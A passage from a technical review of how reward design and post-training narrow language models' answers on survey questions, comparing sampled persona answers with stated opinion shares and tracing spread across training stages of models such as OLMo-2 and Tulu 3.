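Rewarding answers by their national popularity gives every persona the same reward for "yes". In the first country, this trains personas from the second half to say "yes" even though 70% of the people they represent say "no". Popularity rewards therefore have to use each group's own figures for the groups' answers to differ.

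Matching within each half preserves the difference between the halves in the first country, but exaggerates it. The true gap in "yes" answers is 50 percentage points, and the model's is 100. The total looks fine, at 50/50 instead of 55/45. So does the dispersion ratio, which is 1.005. To see what has gone wrong, split the variance of the answers (with yes as 1 and no as 0) into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance between group averages.

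The variance in the real population is 0.2475, of which 0.185 is within the halves and 0.0625 is between them, so about three quarters of the disagreement is among people in the same half. The modal personas have a variance of 0.25, all of it between the halves. The model has removed the disagreement within each half and increased the disagreement between them. In the second country, the real variance is 0.21, with 0.20 within the halves and 0.01 between them, and the modal personas have no variance.

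More detailed personas help only as far as the details predict people's answers. Even if 80% of the people in every group defined by age, religion and region gave the same answer, a model rewarded for matches would still leave out the answers of the other 20%.

Researchers who find too little spread among simulated respondents therefore need to know whether it is missing between personas or within each persona's answers. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of personas' answers stayed near half the human figure at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3. It attributes this to the personas being too similar to one another, which temperature can't fix because it only makes each separate call more random. That may well be right, but the flat result is weak evidence for it. If each persona's probabilities were as concentrated as those Jang and colleagues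 measured in GPT-4o, changing the temperature within this range would also have little effect on the spread within personas.

### Penalties for leaving a reference model

Developers rarely maximise a reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this stage of training. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the objective becomes

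Σ r(i) p(i) − β Σ r(i) ln(r(i)/r₀(i)),

where r₀ is the reference and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in general. Here, setting the slope in every r(i) to the same value gives p(i) − β ln(r(i)/r₀(i)) = constant, and therefore

r(i) ∝ r₀(i) × exp(p(i)/β).

If the reference model gives all three answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the weights are exp(6), exp(3) and exp(1), and the optimal probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 1%.

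| Reference | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 94.7 / 4.7 / 0.6 | 42.6 / 31.6 / 25.8 |
| True shares, 60/30/10 | 97.5 / 2.4 / 0.1 | 68.0 / 25.2 / 6.9 |

When the reference already matches the group, every finite β makes the match worse. If the reference instead gives every answer equal weight, a strong penalty gives the majority too little weight and a weak one gives it too much. No β in between is right, because getting "agree" and "neither" into their true 2:1 ratio requires a β of 0.43, while the 3:1 ratio between "neither" and "disagree" requires 0.18.

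*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that such a penalty prevents mode collapse, in the sense that every answer the reference could give keeps a probability above zero. The 94.7/4.7/0.6 model also meets this condition. That may be enough for a developer who wants a model to keep exploring, but it is a very weak standard for representing a tenth of the population.

The formula preserves the reference's ratio between two answers only when they earn equal rewards. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that even this can fail when the model cannot represent the ideal distribution exactly. In that case, if β is small, any gain in the share of rewarded answers outweighs staying close to the reference, and training shifts the model towards a few answers that reliably earn the reward. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

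An entropy bonus is a different addition, which rewards the model for spreading its answers out. Added to the popularity reward, it has the same effect as a KL penalty with an even reference, so it gives 95/5/1 at a weight of 0.1. The result changes if the reward is the logarithm of each answer's share. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the objective is

Σ r(i) ln p(i) − Σ r(i) ln r(i) = −Σ r(i) ln(r(i)/p(i)).

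The right-hand side is a negative Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the optimum is the true distribution. Xiao and colleagues reach the same rule by starting from the desired result. They prove that for a model to reproduce the preferences in its reward model, the term added to the reward must be the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives its answer, apart from less important terms. The average of this term over the model's answers is the entropy.

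The optimum depends on the weight of the entropy bonus. At weight 0.5 it is proportional to the squares of the shares, which gives 78/20/2, and at weight 2 it is proportional to their square roots, which gives 47/33/19. Replacing the entropy bonus with a KL penalty of weight 1 makes the optimum proportional to the reference times the true shares, so a reference that was already right leads to 78/20/2 again. Xiao and colleagues object to this bias in standard preference training.

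In tests on two language models, a version of the rule reduced the divergence between each trained model and its reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with standard training. The trained models were still far from matching their reward models. Another drawback for survey data is that the rule needs the share of respondents who chose each option. It can't use a single respondent's answer, which gives one option a share of 1 and the rest a share of 0, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity.

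### Rewards that stop at the true shares

A reward can work with one respondent at a time if each answer becomes less rewarding as the model gives it more often. The simplest way is to subtract the model's own probability:

reward = (1 if the answer matches, otherwise 0) − r(answer).

Averaged over respondents, the reward for answer i is p(i) − r(i), where p(i) is the share of respondents who give that answer and r(i) is the probability the model assigns to it. If the model's probabilities match the respondents' 60/30/10 split, all three average rewards are zero, so training doesn't shift them on average. If the model's probabilities are 80/15/5, the average rewards are −0.20, +0.15 and +0.05, so training lowers the probability of "agree".

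Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, set out a short proof that this reward follows the Brier score. Write ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's parameters. The policy gradient averages reward × ∇ ln r(i) over the model's answers, and r(i) ∇ ln r(i) = ∇r(i), so

Σ r(i) (p(i) − r(i)) ∇ ln r(i) = Σ (p(i) − r(i)) ∇r(i) = −½ ∇ Σ (r(i) − p(i))².

The last sum is the part of the Brier penalty that a model can reduce, so each update moves the model, on average, in the direction that lowers the penalty, at half the rate of training on the penalty directly.

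The proof works only if the software treats the subtracted probability as a fixed number when it computes each update. A developer who instead maximised the average reward directly, Σ r(i)(p(i) − r(i)), would end up at about 47/32/22. The original GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards. *SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) omits this step because, with two options, the rescaled rewards no longer depend on how far the stated probability is from the outcome.

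Gan and colleagues tested the reward on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that chooses among stated options. The model sampled 32 answers to each training question. For items labelled by a crowd, the reward replaced the match with the share of annotators who chose the sampled answer. Accuracy was about the same as with ordinary supervised training on the same data (71.7% against 72.0%), and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.093 to 0.076. So rewarding popularity does not harm either measure once the model's own probability is subtracted from the reward. However, the model became slightly worse at lowering its confidence when a question lacked the evidence needed to answer it.

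Supervised training is a serious alternative to reinforcement learning here. Antunes and colleagues point out that when the right label is known, applying the scoring rule directly reaches the same optimum without the noise of sampling. Reinforcement learning is more useful when the model writes out reasoning before it answers, because its overall probability of saying "agree" is then an average over all the reasoning it might have written, which nobody can compute exactly.

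Several draws get round this. Cheng and colleagues use the corrected Brier score for pooled draws as a training reward and give each draw credit for its own part in the score. Up to a constant factor, the credit is

(1 if the draw matches the respondent, otherwise 0) − (share of the other draws that gave the same answer).

This is the previous reward, except that the model's probability of giving an answer is estimated by the share of the other draws with that answer. Suppose that eight draws give five "agree", two "neither" and one "disagree", and the respondent answered "neither". Each "neither" gets 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, each "agree" gets −4/7 = −0.57, and the "disagree" gets 0. If the respondent answered "agree" instead, each "agree" gets only 1 − 4/7 = 0.43, because four of the other seven draws were also "agree".

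If all eight draws are identical, they all get the same credit, so they give GRPO no training signal. This reward can keep a model from collapsing, but it may be slow to repair one that has already collapsed.

Dividing by the model's probability, instead of subtracting it, also leads to the true shares. Sinha and colleagues propose this and show that the resulting probabilities are stable when they are proportional to the rewards. Applied to matches, the average update is

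Σ r(i) × (p(i)/r(i)) × ∇ ln r(i) = Σ p(i) ∇ ln r(i),

which is the slope of the expected logarithmic score. So subtraction gives the Brier score and division gives the logarithmic score, with the latter's familiar sensitivity to rare answers: a match on an answer with a probability of 1% earns 100. Sinha and colleagues estimate the probability from each answer's frequency in the group of samples and put a floor under it to prevent extreme weights. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good regions, GRPO settled on one of them, while their version covered them all and cut the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller.

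A model can also be trained on the logarithmic score by rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared this reward with match and probability rewards on mathematics problems. The logarithmic reward gave similar or better success rates and was the only one to keep the probability of the reference answers at a reasonable level. The other two did much worse on that measure than ordinary supervised training.

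If a model reasons before it answers, the developer must also choose whether to score the distribution from each run or the distribution pooled across runs. Suppose a model ends every run certain of one answer, which is "agree" in 60% of runs, "neither" in 30% and "disagree" in 10%, and these shares match the group's opinions perfectly. Under the Brier reward, 2Σ r(i)p(i) − Σ r(i)², the pooled distribution earns 0.46, while the single-run distributions earn −0.08 on average. Gao and colleagues show that the difference, here 0.54, is exactly the amount of disagreement between runs, so scoring the pooled distribution rewards runs for disagreeing. This may not matter to someone who collects many answers for silicon sampling, but the probabilities from any single run will be badly wrong.

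They tested both options on sentence pairs that 100 annotators had each labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. They trained on one annotator's label at a time. Scoring each run separately made the runs nearly identical and brought them closer to the annotators' distribution. It also brought the average of 16 runs closer, although the other option was meant to improve that average.

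### Rewarding a stated distribution

The rewards discussed so far all train the probabilities with which the model gives each answer. A developer can instead ask the model to state what share of the population holds each view, and score that statement against one respondent's answer. The expected reward is still linear in the probabilities of the model's possible statements, so training concentrates on the statement with the best average score. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, that statement is the true distribution. The concentration that removes minority answers under the earlier rewards is useful here, because reporting the true distribution every time scores better on average than varying the report.

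Kallel and colleagues prove a version of this for an image classifier that revises its stated probabilities over several steps and earns a reward for each improvement in the logarithmic score. If the model can represent the true probabilities, the best policy is to state them at every step, with no randomness. A score that isn't proper, such as total variation distance, would train the model to state 100/0/0 instead.

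A halfway version asks for one answer and a confidence in it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) adds a scoring rule for the stated confidence to the usual reward for a correct answer. With the Brier score,

reward = match − (confidence − match)²,

where match is 1 or 0. Whatever the answer, the best confidence is its true share. An answer held by a share p then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which is 0.36 for "agree", 0.09 for "neither" and 0.01 for "disagree". The model learns to say "agree, 60%". That is more informative than the modal answer alone, but it doesn't reveal how the other 40% are divided.

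The paper proves that this works only if the scoring rule's penalty is suitably bounded. The logarithmic score's penalty is unbounded. If it replaces the Brier term, "agree, 60%" scores 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. An answer that nobody holds, stated with 0% confidence, scores 0, so the model gets a higher score for giving a wrong answer.

None of these rewards for statements directly affects which answer the model gives when someone asks for only one, so the gap Jang and colleagues found in GPT-4o could remain.

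## Prompting experiments: sampling from a model against asking it for the shares

A model that always gives the most common answer when asked for one may still be able to state how opinion is divided. Researchers have tested this by sampling answers from a model and also asking the same model what share of a group would give each answer. In most of these tests, the stated shares were closer to people's real answers than the sampled answers were.

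### Three ways to read the same model

Meister and colleagues compared three methods. They read the probabilities a model gave to the answer letters, had it write a sequence of 30 draws (such as "ABBBAABD"), and asked it to state the shares. Their questions came from OpinionQA, with results by party, sex and race, from GlobalOpinionQA, and from a new dataset, NYT Book Opinions. For the new dataset, 346 people read summaries of well-known books and rated how likely they were to read each one. The book questions tested whether models could predict tastes that are only loosely related to politics.

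They also varied how they steered the model towards a group. In persona steering, the prompt named the group to simulate. In few-shot steering, it also gave the group's real answers to the five most similar questions. The table shows the total variation distance from the group's real answers, averaged over both kinds of steering and all three datasets.

| Model | Stated shares | 30 written draws | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature-scaled |
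|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

An even split across the options would score 0.363, and always giving the group's most common answer would score 0.712. Stated shares scored better than the even split for every model, while unscaled token probabilities scored worse than it for all three models for which they were available.

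Stated shares were also more accurate than written draws for every model, but some of that gap may be due to chance, because even 30 random draws from the true distribution would be off by 0.115 on average. If this error combines with the model's other errors as independent errors do, it explains roughly a quarter of the gap for Claude Opus, half for GPT-4 and most of it for GPT-3.5.

Few-shot steering did better than persona steering for every model except GPT-3.5. Persona steering also produced stereotypes. When simulating Democrats, the models put 13% of answers on "very unlikely" to read a book and 25% on "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%.

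Crowd workers tried the same task on the American survey questions and the books, and their guesses were off by 0.250 on average. When stating shares, every model except GPT-3.5 did better than the crowd workers, and GPT-4 did best at 0.204. Meister and colleagues did not find this very encouraging, because people are known to be poor at guessing the views of the opposing party, and nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about other people.

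### Why token probabilities mislead

Token probabilities need only one call and no parsing, which helps explain why early studies of models' opinions relied on them. One problem is that they are too sharp, with nearly all the probability on one or two letters. Meister and colleagues showed this with a biased coin. Even when the prompt gave the chance of heads, the probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the correct values, while the shares that models stated and the sequences of flips they wrote were much closer.

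Jang and colleagues found that stating a target split in the prompt can make a model concentrate even more of its probability on one answer. Without a target, GPT-4o's top two answers were 6.5 logit units apart, which means odds of about 665 to 1. When the prompt asked for a 70/30 split, the gap grew to 14.75 units, or about 2.5 million to 1. The instruction seems to have worked as a hint about which answer to give.

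In Meister and colleagues' test, temperature scaling halved GPT-4's error but hardly helped Llama 3. Llama's probabilities may also have ranked the answers in the wrong order, which temperature scaling can't correct.

Another problem is that a letter's probability can depend on its place in the list as well as the opinion beside it. Suppose a model always picks the first option. It will appear to represent a group in which everyone agrees if "agree" comes first, and one in which everyone disagrees if "disagree" does. Averaging over both orders gives an even split, which looks like a divided public but contains no information about public opinion. Jang and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who found that reordering the options moved models' survey answers towards an even split.

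Shuffling the options therefore sensibly removes the model's preference for certain positions, but a better score afterwards is weak evidence that the model knows the group's opinions. An even split across the options scores better than a concentrated answer that is often wrong, as it did in Meister and colleagues' benchmark.

### Asking for one random draw

A model can fail to sample a group's opinions because it hasn't learned them or because it can't draw at random. To isolate the second cause, Jang and colleagues put the target distribution in the prompt, as in the 70/30 test, where GPT-4o answered A every time. When they changed the target to 30% A and 70% B, it answered B every time. When they asked for 1 half the time and 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4, it answered 1 in all 200 calls.

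GPT-4o did no better with simple random choices. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. With 42 forbidden, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. Asked for a number from 1 to 10, it gave 7 in 97% of calls, and asked to flip a fair coin, it gave heads 85% of the time.

The researchers then tried eight ways of asking for a single draw on five targets. Some prompts described the model's past errors, named the bias or gave 20 example draws. The average distance from the target stayed between 0.43 and 0.52.

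One of the eight prompts told the model to use a standard sampling algorithm, which was to write down a random number between 0 and 1 and convert it into an answer. For the 70/30 target, a number below 0.7 meant A. Across 200 calls, the model's numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the answer was always A. The model followed the algorithm correctly but could not supply the randomness the algorithm needs.

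Asking the model to state the probabilities, or to list 20 draws in one reply, cut the average distance to 0.03. The lists were not random either, since their order was almost the same from one call to the next, and for the fair coin the model tended to alternate heads and tails. Someone who uses such lists as simulated respondents can trust the totals more than the order, but the original failure returns if the list has only one draw.

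These tests show that GPT-4o is bad at sampling, but they provide little evidence about its knowledge of public opinion. The prompt included the correct shares, so the model only had to copy them to describe them.

### Personas against one reported distribution

Survey questions are a harder test because the model has to supply the shares itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales and wrote 100 personas, each with a race, sex, age, education, income and party. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona, and they pooled the answers. Separately, they asked the model once per question for the whole population's shares, without personas.

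The pooled personas were 0.46 from Pew's results on average, and the single reported distribution was 0.22 away. Chance explains little of the personas' error, because even on an evenly split question, 100 random draws from the true distribution would be off by only about 0.08.

To see whether the personas' answers varied, the researchers ran each of 100 persona-question pairs 50 times. In 57% of the pairs, the model gave the same answer in all 50 runs, and in 80% it gave one answer more than 90% of the time.

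A description with six attributes fits many people who disagree with one another, and a persona that always gives the same answer leaves out that disagreement. It could still be a good simulation of one person, since a real person would usually give the same answer twice.

Jang and colleagues also checked whether the choice of personas explained the result, by drawing each question's personas from the people who had actually answered it, using the survey's weights. The distance was 0.48, not significantly different from before. Sampling also did no better where the model's knowledge was poor. On the 25 questions with the least accurate stated shares, those shares were still closer to Pew's results than the pooled personas were, at 0.34 against 0.49. Selecting those questions biased the comparison against stated shares.

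Some simulations need an answer from each persona. For these, Jang and colleagues propose varying the prompt between calls, using four option orders, three phrasings of the question and three placements of the persona description. The method, which they call Prompt-Perturbed Argyle after an earlier persona method by Argyle and others, needs no extra calls. The table shows distances from Pew's results on the 100 questions, though two of the open models failed to return usable stated shares for some questions.

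| Model | Pooled personas | Pooled personas, varied prompts | Reported distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.436 | 0.276 | 0.293 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.525 | 0.345 | 0.241 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.465 | 0.304 | 0.240 |

Varying the prompt helped every model, and on Llama it did slightly better than the reported distribution. On a 13-question subset, changing only the option order produced 60% of GPT-4o's gain, changing only the phrasing produced 56%, and changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words produced 13%.

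Almost any added spread would improve such concentrated answers, so the researchers looked for signs that the new spread was informative. The gap between Democratic and Republican personas pointed in the same direction as Pew's on 19 of 25 questions, up from 16. With Qwen3 8B, the pooled answers were closer to the model's own stated shares than to an even split on 73 of 100 questions. So varying the prompt does more than flatten the answers, though nobody has explained why a new option order should bring out a minority view. It can also make results worse. On eight two-option questions, it increased Qwen2.5's distance from 0.150 to 0.222.

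Extra randomness also makes each simulated person less consistent. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, compared personas with people who had answered the same survey questions twice, ten days apart. They tried higher temperatures, instructions to be diverse and longer life stories on Qwen3.8-27B. With these changes, the personas' answers were only 33% to 59% as consistent as people's, so a simulated repeat survey would show far too many people changing their minds. They did not test Jang and colleagues' method, but it too works by making each persona's answers vary. The inconsistency matters much more for following simulated people over time than for getting one set of totals.

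### Predicting the shares and predicting the majority

Stated shares are better for some purposes but not all. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on annotation tasks in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* The models predicted how people would label hate speech, label emotions in online posts, and choose the more helpful of two chatbot responses. The comparison covered 120 combinations of four model sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, five datasets, three kinds of reasoning, and prompts with and without examples.

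In 92.5% of the settings, the shares the model stated were closer to the annotators' real split than the shares estimated by sampling, but they were better at predicting the majority's label in only 28.3%. On items where annotators were deeply divided, the stated shares were closer in 98.3% of settings.

The sampling prompt explains much of this. The researchers asked the model for the most likely human label ten times and used the frequencies of its answers as a distribution. Each run was therefore meant to produce the most common answer, which is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring but a poor one when the target is the full split.

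Suppose 60% of annotators call a post hateful. If a model is sampled ten times and answers "hateful" every time, it predicts the majority view correctly, but its answers imply a share of 100%, which is 40 points too high. If the model is asked for the share and says 45%, it is only 15 points off but gets the majority view wrong.

A perfectly accurate reported distribution would score best on both measures, because its largest share would belong to the majority's label. The 28.3% therefore reflects errors in the stated shares, which are most likely to put the wrong label first when the true split is close to even. The 92.5% compares stated shares with repeated guesses at the majority view, so it doesn't measure how well a model would do if asked to answer as a randomly chosen annotator.

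A developer who wants one label per item can reasonably ask the model repeatedly for the most likely label, but should not use the frequencies of its answers to find the items on which people disagree.

### Other ways to pool personas

Researchers can keep personas and still ask for shares by having each persona's call return a distribution, then averaging. In principle this gives the right total, because

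share of answer i = Σ w(g) × p(i | g),

where w(g) is the share of the population in group g, and p(i | g) is the share of that group who give answer i. For the country whose halves split 80/20 and 60/40, this gives the true total of 70/30, not the 100/0 that comes from pooling each half's most common answer.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) ran this comparison in a pilot study with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Averaging the personas' distributions came consistently closer to real OpinionQA results than pooling their single choices, with 30, 50 or 100 personas. Using more than 30 personas added little. The single choices were often concentrated on one option, leaving others with no votes. The personas in the pilot were based on a single attribute, such as being female, so there was little to make them differ.

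Once each call returns a distribution, detailed personas may not add much. In the main experiments, Claude wrote personas from people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, prompts that named one demographic attribute produced distributions at a distance of 0.151 from the real group results. The distance was 0.163 with personas from shopping histories, and 0.169 with either personas from film reviews or no information about the group.

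Personas did better when the researchers built them from people's true demographics and their answers to 80% of the survey's questions, which requires running most of the survey first. On the remaining questions, the average distance over three such splits was 0.134, compared with 0.149 for naming one attribute.

In *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model picks relevant attributes from a list for each question and country (age and gender are always included), and public statistics supply the possible combinations. The model then writes a persona for each combination and several perspectives that such a person might have. A second model reads the question with each perspective, and its token probabilities give one distribution per perspective. The method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

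The researchers tested four open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 28,763 country–question pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. With Qwen2.5 7B, the new method's average Jensen–Shannon distance from the real answers was 0.268, compared with 0.391 when the prompt named only the country and 0.355 for Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on texts from different communities. The new method had the lowest distance for all four models.

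Variation within groups mattered a great deal. For countries with individual survey records, using one perspective per group instead of several raised the distance from 0.211 to 0.314. This fits the problem with deterministic personas, because a single perspective makes everyone in a group sound alike. The listed temperature of 0.1 for this step may also have contributed. If it applied to the token probabilities, it would turn a 70/30 split into 99.98/0.02, and nearly all the spread would have to come from differences between perspectives.

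Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated population, at 0.268 against 0.275 for Qwen2.5. By the formula above, population weights should be best if each group's distribution is right. But Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors, and equal weights reduced the effect of those errors. They don't claim that equal weighting is generally better or fairer, and it would be a strange rule for a country where one group has 1% of the people and another has 40%. The study also doesn't test the simplest alternative, asking the same models to state each country's shares.

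Bang and colleagues instead give each persona lasting differences from its party. Each one gets a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which it departs from the party line. They then sharpen the persona's answers to make them consistent, and adjust the totals to match published survey results. When they compared methods at the same level of consistency, theirs came closest to the real correlations between people's answers in all six combinations of model and survey. It can't estimate unknown shares, though, because it needs the real totals as input.

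### Drawing from the stated shares with an outside program

Someone who needs individual answers can ask the model for the shares and use ordinary software to make the random draws. If the model says 60% agree, 30% neither agree nor disagree and 10% disagree, the program draws a uniform random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.6 means "agree", one from 0.6 to 0.9 means "neither", and anything higher means "disagree". Meister and colleagues recommend this approach for models that state shares much better than they sample.

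Jang and colleagues tested it on their five synthetic targets. With 200 draws made outside the model from the shares GPT-4o stated, the results were between 0.01 and 0.045 from the target, while GPT-4o's own draws were between 0.30 and 0.74 away.

Drawing answers from the stated shares only adds noise, so a researcher who wants only totals should use the shares directly. A researcher who wants 1,000 simulated respondents could avoid sampling noise by assigning exactly 600, 300 and 100 of them to the three answers in random order.

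A researcher can preserve differences between groups by asking for each group's shares separately and drawing answers within each group. Correlations between questions are harder to preserve. Suppose half of a population supports each of two policies, and everyone who supports one also supports the other. Independent draws would still put a quarter of respondents in each of the four combinations of answers. Bang and colleagues tested this kind of sampler using real survey shares for each party and no language model. The correlations between answers on unrelated issues were about half as strong as in the human data.

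In theory, a researcher could ask the model for the shares on the second question among people who gave each answer to the first. But ten yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and the model's estimates for rare combinations would probably be poor. Outside draws therefore work best for one question at a time.

They also supply only an answer. If simulated people must then talk or act, the program could write each drawn answer into a persona's description, but correct opinions may not lead to realistic behaviour. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* reports that a persona calibrated on survey data still chose the cheapest option about 80% of the time in a booking task. The share choosing comfort rose with the persona's income, from 0% to 7% to 32%.

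### Tests of newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or 2025. Jang and colleagues repeated their synthetic tests on five other models and found large differences. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, came up in only 11% of calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 in all 200 calls. All five models matched the targets almost perfectly when they wrote a list of 20 draws.

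In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on economic games and a personality questionnaire. For most general-purpose models, the distributions they stated were closer to human behaviour than the ones they produced by simulating participants. In a game where a player decides how much of $100 to give to a stranger, the simulated results of all nine proprietary models were exactly the same distance from the human results, as one would expect if each model gave the same amount every time. For models that other researchers had fine-tuned on behavioural data, simulated distributions tended to be more accurate than stated ones. The advantage of stated distributions thus seems to depend on how a model was trained.

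In October 2026, Bang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol answer a whole questionnaire as each persona, using one call per persona. Among personas from the same party, the standard deviation of the answers was only 41% of the human figure, and party explained 7.6 times as much of the variation as it did among real respondents. They did not ask the model to state the shares. No published study appears to compare sampling with asking for the shares on opinion questions for any model from late 2026, so it is unclear whether stated shares still have the advantage they had with GPT-4o.

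## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Most of the models in the prompting experiments had already been post-trained, so those experiments can't show when the models lost their spread of opinion. To find out, researchers give the same questions to a base model and to the versions its developers trained from it. They mostly find that post-training narrows a model's answers, but they disagree about which stage causes this.

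### An early sign from 2023

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA. Some were base models and others had been tuned, several of them on human feedback. One tuned model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its answers implied that over 99% of people approved of Joe Biden.

The researchers then made a "modal" version of each political group's opinions by sharpening the distribution of the group's real answers, as a low temperature would, until the most common answer dominated. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened opinions of liberals and moderates better than their real ones. Someone who compared only the most common answers would have called the model highly representative of Democrats, even though it left out Democrats who disagree with their party's majority.

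The model also scored lower than the base model davinci on the similarity measure based on Wasserstein distance. For moderates, it scored 0.705 and davinci scored 0.792. However, AI21's tuned model scored 0.804 for moderates, close to the 0.810 of the base model j1-grande, so tuning did not always lower the score this much.

The base models' high scores are not strong evidence that they knew about American opinion. The model ada scored best for every ideological group, but it is much smaller than davinci and probably didn't know the most. A model that is unsure spreads its probability over the options, which can earn a high score on questions that divide people.

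### Two traces through post-training

Some developers release a copy of the model after every stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage the answers change. The table shows these changes for OLMo-2 and Tulu 3, which its developers trained from Llama 3.1 70B. The measure for OLMo-2 is the total variation distance between the model's answers and a target distribution, so higher is worse. The measure for Tulu 3 is the dispersion ratio, where 1 means the model's answers are as spread out as human answers.

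| After this stage | OLMo-2: distance from target | Llama 3.1 to Tulu 3: dispersion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (base model) | 0.236 | 1.22 |
| Instruction tuning | 0.321 | 0.59 |
| Preference tuning | 0.411 | 0.64 |
| RLVR | 0.442 | 0.60 |

The OLMo-2 trace comes from Jang and colleagues, who asked for one random draw per call from five stated target distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split. Like their tests of GPT-4o, it measures the ability to draw at random, not knowledge of public opinion. In three other model families, the average distance from the target rose from about 0.2 in the base models to 0.34 (Llama 3.1 8B), 0.45 (Mistral 7B) and 0.54 (Qwen2.5 7B) in the tuned models. Mistral's public description includes supervised tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so such feedback does not seem necessary for the decline in sampling ability. The base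 models also sampled poorly, and all three failed on both of the uneven five-way targets.

Jang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder to check whether further training of any kind could have caused the damage. This model starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 and adds trillions of tokens of ordinary pretraining. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

They also blended the weights of base and tuned models while keeping the prompt fixed:

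weights = base + α × (tuned − base).

The model at α = 0 is the base model, at α = 1 it is the tuned model, and at α = 1.25 its weights go past the tuned model's in the same direction. For OLMo-2 after instruction tuning, the distance was 0.236, 0.317 and 0.410 at these three points. For Qwen2.5 it was 0.198, 0.459 and 0.519. Since only the weights changed, the prompt can't explain the increase. The prompt may explain some of the original gap, though, because the tuned Qwen2.5's distance was 0.540 in the ordinary comparison and 0.459 in this one.

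To produce the Tulu 3 trace, Ziaei had each model answer six World Values Survey questions as personas based on real respondents from 12 countries. Instruction tuning halved the spread of the answers, leaving about a third of the human variance, while the share that exactly matched the respondents' answers rose only from 50.3% to 51.2%. Some of the lost spread was error, since answers were off by an average of 1.12 scale points in the base model and 0.93 after instruction tuning. Even so, the base model's pooled answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.52 from the human ones, the lowest of any model in the study, compared with 0.71 after instruction tuning.

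The dispersion ratio also fell less for five Western countries than for the other seven, which included Nigeria, Indonesia and Brazil. In the base model, the ratio was almost the same for both groups (1.21 and 1.22). After instruction tuning, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others, and most of that gap remained after the later stages.

One weakness of this trace is that the largest drop coincides with a change in prompt format. The base model received a plain text-completion prompt, and the tuned models received a chat prompt. The blending experiment makes it likely that the weights matter too, but Ziaei did not run such an experiment on Tulu 3.

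The traces differ on the effect of reinforcement learning. In OLMo-2, RLVR moved the answers a further 0.031 from the target, about 15% of the total increase in distance. In Tulu 3, it left the Wasserstein distance at 0.69 and lowered the dispersion ratio by 0.04, which is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure. The traces differ even more on preference tuning, which accounted for 44% of the increase in OLMo-2 but slightly restored the spread in Tulu 3.

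Both findings could be right, because the two studies measured different kinds of spread. Jang and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the same prompt, while Ziaei took only the most likely answer for each persona. If a training stage raised the probability of every persona's top answer from 60% to 95%, repeated sampling would show a large change, but Ziaei's method would show none.

Neither trace tests the argument that rewarding matches with individual people favours the majority, because neither RLVR stage used survey answers.

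### Data, method and the order of the stages

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that share a base model. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested topics, and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

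| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

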